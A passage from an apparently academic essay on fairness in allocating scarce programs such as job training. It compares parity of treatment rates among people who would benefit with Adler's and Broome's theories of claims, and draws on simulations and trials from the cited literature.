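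Adler's account explains why responders have claims, but it doesn't support equal treatment rates. It holds that an outcome is more just than another if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody, and that exchanging people's positions makes an outcome neither more nor less just. Under the original policy in Example 2, 550 people find work, and under the policy that satisfies parity, 533 do. Suppose a job is equally good for everyone and nothing else affects their well-being. By the second principle, it doesn't matter which 533 people find work, so we can imagine that they are all among the 550. The original policy is then better for 17 people and worse for nobody, so by the first principle it is more just, despite its 12.5-point gap.

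### Equal chances for equal claims

The premise about equal chances comes from the philosopher John Broome, who holds that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. As Castro explains in *Broomean(ish) Algorithmic Fairness?*, a claim in Broome's sense is a reason to give someone a good because we owe it to that person. Broome gives needs, general rights and debts of gratitude as examples of what creates a claim, but he offers no complete theory. An employment office has a reason to train people who would then find work, since this raises employment, but Broome's theory leaves open whether the office owes them the training.

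Some goods, such as kidneys, cannot be divided. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, the only way to satisfy both claims equally is to give it to neither. Broome thinks that would be wrong, because we also have reason to satisfy claims. He recommends a lottery as a substitute for full fairness. On his view, fairness concerns only how people fare relative to one another. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes him as saying that people with equal claims who all get the same amount have been treated "with perfect fairness", however small the amount. In Example 2, an office that cannot take group membership into account must use a lottery, which helps 400 people instead of 550. On Broome's view, that lottery could be fairer than the original policy and still be the wrong choice.

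In *The Fairness in Algorithmic Fairness*, Holm (2023) applies Broome's theory to statistical criteria, reading each as a different view of who has an equal claim. In *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, Castro and Loi object that equal rates between groups do not give individuals equal chances. They point out that a system could treat men and women at equal rates, and Black and white people at equal rates, while giving Black women a smaller chance.

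Example 2 illustrates their objection. After the office equalizes the rates at two-thirds, a responder's chance of a place is 100 percent in B's upper half, 89 percent in A's upper half, 11 percent in B's lower half, and zero in A's lower half. This does not refute the argument above, because equal chances still imply equal rates, but it shows that the argument proves more than its supporters may want. If every responder is owed an equal chance, the office must either identify responders perfectly or draw lots among all applicants. A defender of parity who lets the office rank people by expected benefit has to explain why unequal chances are acceptable within a group but not between groups.

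On Castro's own proposal, a lottery can be fair even if its result was in some sense determined in advance, provided that nobody lost because of something irrelevant, such as not having friends at the hospital. This would explain why unequal chances are unfair when they depend on race or sex, if these are irrelevant to the claim. However, it supports testing whether group membership influenced the decision, which is close to counterfactual fairness. The separate cut-offs that equalize responder treatment rates might fail such a test, because someone in A's upper half who narrowly missed a place would have had one as a member of B's upper half.

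Another option is to compare people's prospects given only the facts that matter morally. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, ask for equal chances among people who are alike in the features that justify unequal outcomes. If responding is the only such feature, the relevant chance is a responder's chance of treatment when we know nothing else about them except their group, and responder-conditional parity equalizes it. Castro and Loi consider a similar idea, in which the claimants are "statistical individuals" such as the average woman who would repay a loan. They think this idea needs much more work, and it is not obvious that an average person can be wronged.

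### Claims of unequal strength

Some responders may have stronger claims than others. On Adler's account, the size of the gain and the person's level of well-being both affect the strength of a claim. One responder may find a well-paid permanent job after the course, while another finds a few months of casual work. One may have savings and a working spouse, while another is about to lose a home. The responder treatment rate counts each of them once, regardless of these differences.

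Equal rates can even be unfair by Broome's standard. Suppose some responders have claims twice as strong as others, and the office gives them an 80 percent chance of a place and the others a 40 percent chance. If half of A's responders have strong claims but only a quarter of B's do, the responder treatment rates are 60 percent in A and 50 percent in B. The office fails the audit even though it gives people with equally strong claims the same chance in both groups.

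An auditor can answer this objection by comparing only responders whose claims are about equally strong. Dividing them by need is fairly easy if the office records income or housing status before the course. Dividing them by the size of their gain is harder. Even if the course harms nobody, a trial that measures earnings does not show how much each person's earnings rose, so it cannot identify the treatment rate among people with large gains. Smaller groups also make every estimate less precise.

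Some people would add effort to the list and say that an applicant who has searched hard for work has a stronger claim than one who hasn't. Adler set out to include desert of this kind but concluded that it does not fit, because a person's desert can differ between the outcomes being compared. If desert affects claims, one outcome can then be more just than another even though everyone is equally well off in both.

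### Benefits outside the program's goal

Whether an applicant is a responder depends on the outcome the agency chose, but a claim in Adler's sense depends on well-being. The audit would leave out an applicant who would gain confidence or friends from the course but not a job, even though that person would be better off with a place and so has a claim to one. It would include a responder who would find only a miserable job, even though that person may have a weak claim or none.

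The best reply is that people's claims against an institution are narrower than their claims to a good life. A legislature may fund an employment office to get people into work, and the office does not owe a place on a course to someone who would benefit only from the company. This fits Broome's idea of a claim as a duty owed to a person, since different institutions owe people different things. But the reply is convincing only if the institution had good reason to choose the outcome it measures. An office that counts any job within six months as a success, because that figure is easy to report, has not shown that it owes applicants nothing more.

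Applicants' own views also matter. Zezulka and Genin, whose study of Swiss unemployment programs appears below, call their approach "rather paternalistic" and say that future work should accommodate what unemployed people want. An auditor could at least repeat the analysis with several outcomes, such as earnings, job quality and health. If older responders are less likely to get a place no matter which outcome defines response, a poor choice of outcome is unlikely to explain the gap.

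### When discrimination lowers the response

A more serious problem is that responders include only the people whom a treatment would benefit under current conditions. Suppose again that group B in Example 1 has 200 responders but would have 400 if employers judged its trained members fairly. The office trains 150 of the 200 current responders. If it trains the 200 who would benefit only under fair employers at the same 10 percent rate as other non-responders, 20 of them get a place. The audited responder treatment rate is 75 percent in both groups. But only 170, or 42.5 percent, of the 400 members of B whom training would help in a fair labor market get a place.

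A place on the course would not get the other 200 people a job while employers behave as they do, so these people have null claims between being trained and not being trained. But on Adler's account, a person can have a claim between any two outcomes. These people would be much better off if they were trained and employers then hired them fairly, so they have a strong claim to that outcome. If the office could combine the course with placements at employers who have agreed to hire its graduates, many of these people would become responders to the combined program. The auditor overlooks their claim only by treating the course on its own as the only option.

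This suggests reporting each group's responder share next to its responder treatment rate, and investigating why the shares differ. It is only a partial answer, because agencies will often find it easier to report that a program works less well for one group than to change how employers behave. *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods* (Zezulka and Genin, 2024) describes a related case in which Austria's employment service proposed a tool to predict people's chances of finding work. Care obligations lowered the predicted chance, but only for women. The tool's defenders said that it reflected the "harsh reality". The service planned to offer only limited support to people with poor prospects, so an accurate prediction could have further disadvantaged women for the care they provide.

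Discrimination also casts doubt on the premise that group membership makes no difference to claims. Castro usually assumes that race and gender are irrelevant, but sees no reason why they could not give someone a claim in some cases. If the state once excluded members of group B from good schools, it may owe them more help now, in which case equal treatment rates among responders would give B too little.

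### Claims based on expected benefit

When the office decides, it does not know who the responders are. One might conclude that claims should depend on expected benefit, which Kallus and Zhou call the "best guess" available. Two applicants who each have a 50 percent chance of benefiting would then have equal claims, even if only one of them is a responder. This view leads to benefit fairness, which compares people with the same expected benefit. The view also fits Adler's broader theory, which, according to Voorhoeve (2013) in *Matthew D. Adler*, requires governments to maximize the expected value of the sum of g(w). If all applicants are equally badly off, that means training those with the highest expected benefit.

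If claims depended only on expected benefit, people could lose their claims because of the office's ignorance. Suppose the office in Example 2 stopped asking group B about work experience. Every member of B would then have an expected benefit of 40 percent, below the cut-off of 45 percent, so none would get a place. On that view, none of them could complain of unfair treatment, although 400 of them would have found work with the course. More plausibly, those 400 had claims all along and the office failed to find out about them.

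A defender of responder-conditional parity can accept that the office should not be blamed for failing to recognize a particular responder. Castro and Loi's version of Broome's requirement of equal chances covers agents who cannot satisfy claims for "practical or epistemic reasons", and not knowing who responds is an epistemic reason. The office can still estimate what share of each group's responders it reaches, even though it cannot identify any of them.

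Those who base claims on expected benefit might instead follow Broome and give each person a chance of treatment proportional to that benefit. With 1,000 places in Example 2, the chances would be 75 and 25 percent in A's two halves, and 62.5 and 37.5 percent in B's. This weighted lottery would treat 62.5 percent of A's responders but 53 percent of B's, and help about 463 people. *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents’ Claims* (2016) discusses an objection by Kirkpatrick and Eastwood, who find weighted lotteries unacceptable for goods that cannot be divided.

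### Priority by need or by benefit

Many agencies give priority to need. In health-care ethics, one common definition of needing a treatment is being able to benefit from it. By this definition, a dying patient whom a drug cannot help does not need that drug. Responders are then exactly the people who need the treatment, so Broome's list of claims, which includes needs, covers them after all. Critics object that this definition ignores severity. A mildly ill patient and a patient close to death may gain equally from a drug, yet most people would treat the sicker patient first.

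How far the two priorities conflict is partly an empirical question. Sharma and Wilder (2025) studied it in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, using data from five randomized trials: large one-time grants to poor families in India, an American job-training program, a licorice solution for sore throats after surgery, acupuncture for chronic headaches, and small classes in Tennessee schools. They used the control groups to predict how badly each person would fare without treatment, then compared treating the people at highest risk with treating those with the highest estimated benefit.

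In most of the trials, people at higher risk seemed to gain somewhat more, but the estimates were very uncertain. In the job-training trial, risk was essentially unrelated to benefit. The school trial was the only one in which targeting by estimated benefit did significantly better than targeting by risk. Sharma and Wilder conclude that the data from most trials are too limited to predict who will benefit.

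They then simulated better predictions by letting the benefit rule use people's actual outcomes. With these predictions, the benefit rule outperformed the risk rule in all five trials, and it usually stayed ahead unless a policymaker gave people at the 75th percentile of risk at least 4.5 times as much weight as people at the 25th. This probably overstates its advantage, because the simulation seems to have used the same noisy estimates of benefit both to choose people and to score the result. Sharma and Wilder also note that they judge every rule by its consequences. Their comparison therefore can't refute someone who favors targeting by risk because they think the worst-off are owed help, whether or not it improves their outcomes much.

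Zezulka and Genin examined a case in which need affects who is served first and benefit determines which program they get. They used Swiss records from 2003 to simulate how an employment service might assign about 32,000 people to six programs. They estimated that vocational and computer courses reduced the risk of long-term unemployment by about 11 percentage points, while job-search programs raised it by 3.4 points. One rule, modeled on practice in Flanders, served people at the highest risk first. Another, modeled on the Austrian proposal, served people at middling risk first, on the theory that programs do little for those with very good or very bad prospects. Under both rules, each person got the available program with the highest estimated benefit for them.

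The results did not support the theory behind the Austrian rule. That rule and the rule of serving the highest-risk people first both lowered long-term unemployment to 38.6 percent, but serving the highest-risk people first did slightly more to narrow the initial 3.9-point gap between women and men.

| Rule | Gender gap with actual program sizes | Gender gap with programs five times as large |
|---|---|---|
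| Highest risk first | 3.2 points | 0.9 points |
| Middling risk first | 3.4 points | 1.2 points |
| Highest risk first, with equal opportunity imposed on the predictions | 4.1 points | 3.0 points |

The last row shows that a fairness constraint can widen a gap in outcomes. Women had a higher risk of long-term unemployment, and the constraint moved their predicted risk closer to men's, so fewer of them got the effective courses. The constraint applied to predictions of unemployment, not to treatment rates among people who would benefit, so this result is not evidence against responder-conditional parity.

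In a simulation, matching people to programs by estimated benefit instead of at random lowered long-term unemployment by about 1.5 points. The simulation does not account for uncertainty in the estimates, so the true gain may be smaller. An office can reasonably use need to decide whom to serve first and benefit to decide what to offer them. An office with only one course cannot separate these decisions.

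### Maximin and universal provision

Kallus and Zhou mention two alternatives to basing claims on benefit. One is maximin, the principle associated with John Rawls of making the worst-off as well off as possible. They cite a large trial of an intensive anti-poverty program in which the poorest participants seemed to have the smallest lasting gains in income. An agency that cared most about the worst-off might still serve the poorest first. Responder-conditional parity would give the poorest responders no priority over other responders, and it would not count those whom the program could not help.

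Maximin can also apply to groups. In *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026) measure how well a group does by the number of successful allocations per member. For a treatment, this is t_a·q_a, the responder treatment rate times the responder share. The maximin policy is the one that makes the lowest of these figures as high as possible. They prove that it is also the best policy under equal opportunity when the groups have equal base rates (here, responder shares), places are so scarce that every group could use more, and the agency can adjust its rule separately for each group. If one group were ahead, the agency could raise the minimum by moving places to the group behind, so the figures are equal under the maximin policy. Since the responder shares are equal, the responder treatment rates are equal too.

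Example 2 meets these conditions, since 40 percent of each group respond, and the policy that helps about 267 people in each group is also the maximin policy. In Example 1, group A has twice B's share of responders. Under maximin, the aim would be to help equally many people in each group, so the treatment rate among B's responders would have to be twice the rate among A's. This would partly compensate B if discrimination had lowered its response. But this version of maximin is based only on gains, so the policy would be the same even if B's members had also started with much less employment than A's. That is hard to reconcile with a concern for the worst-off.

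Bachmat and Livni Navon also show that both criteria can greatly reduce the number of people helped when an agency knows much more about one group. Suppose two groups, A and B, each have 1,000 people, of whom 100 are responders. The agency has 100 places and can identify all of A's responders but none of B's. If it gave every place to a responder in A, it would help 100 people. To help equal numbers in each group, it would have to give 91 places to B, and would help only about 18 people in total.

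They propose comparing each group's successes with the most the office could achieve by giving that group every place. In this example, the maximum is 100 for A and 10 for B, so the office would split the places equally and help 50 people in A and 5 in B. With two groups, this rule always achieves at least half of the best possible total. But under this rule, B's other responders count as out of reach, even though the office might have reached them by asking better questions.

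The other alternative, universal provision, avoids the problem of choosing recipients. Kallus and Zhou cite critics who object that eligibility rules are hard to enforce and argue that even the most efficient targeting improves welfare less than more resources would. The Swiss simulation gives these critics some support. Making the programs five times as large reduced long-term unemployment by 4 points, from 38.6 to 34.6 percent, compared with 1.5 points from better matching. This assumes that the programs would work as well on that scale.

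If the office in Example 2 trained all 2,000 applicants, every responder in both groups would get a place. Both responder-conditional and unconditional parity would hold, and nobody would need to decide whose claim was stronger. But the second thousand places would lead to only 250 more jobs, compared with 550 from the first thousand, and 1,200 people would take a course that did not get them work. If a treatment burdens people it does not help, treating everyone would also wrong many of those people.
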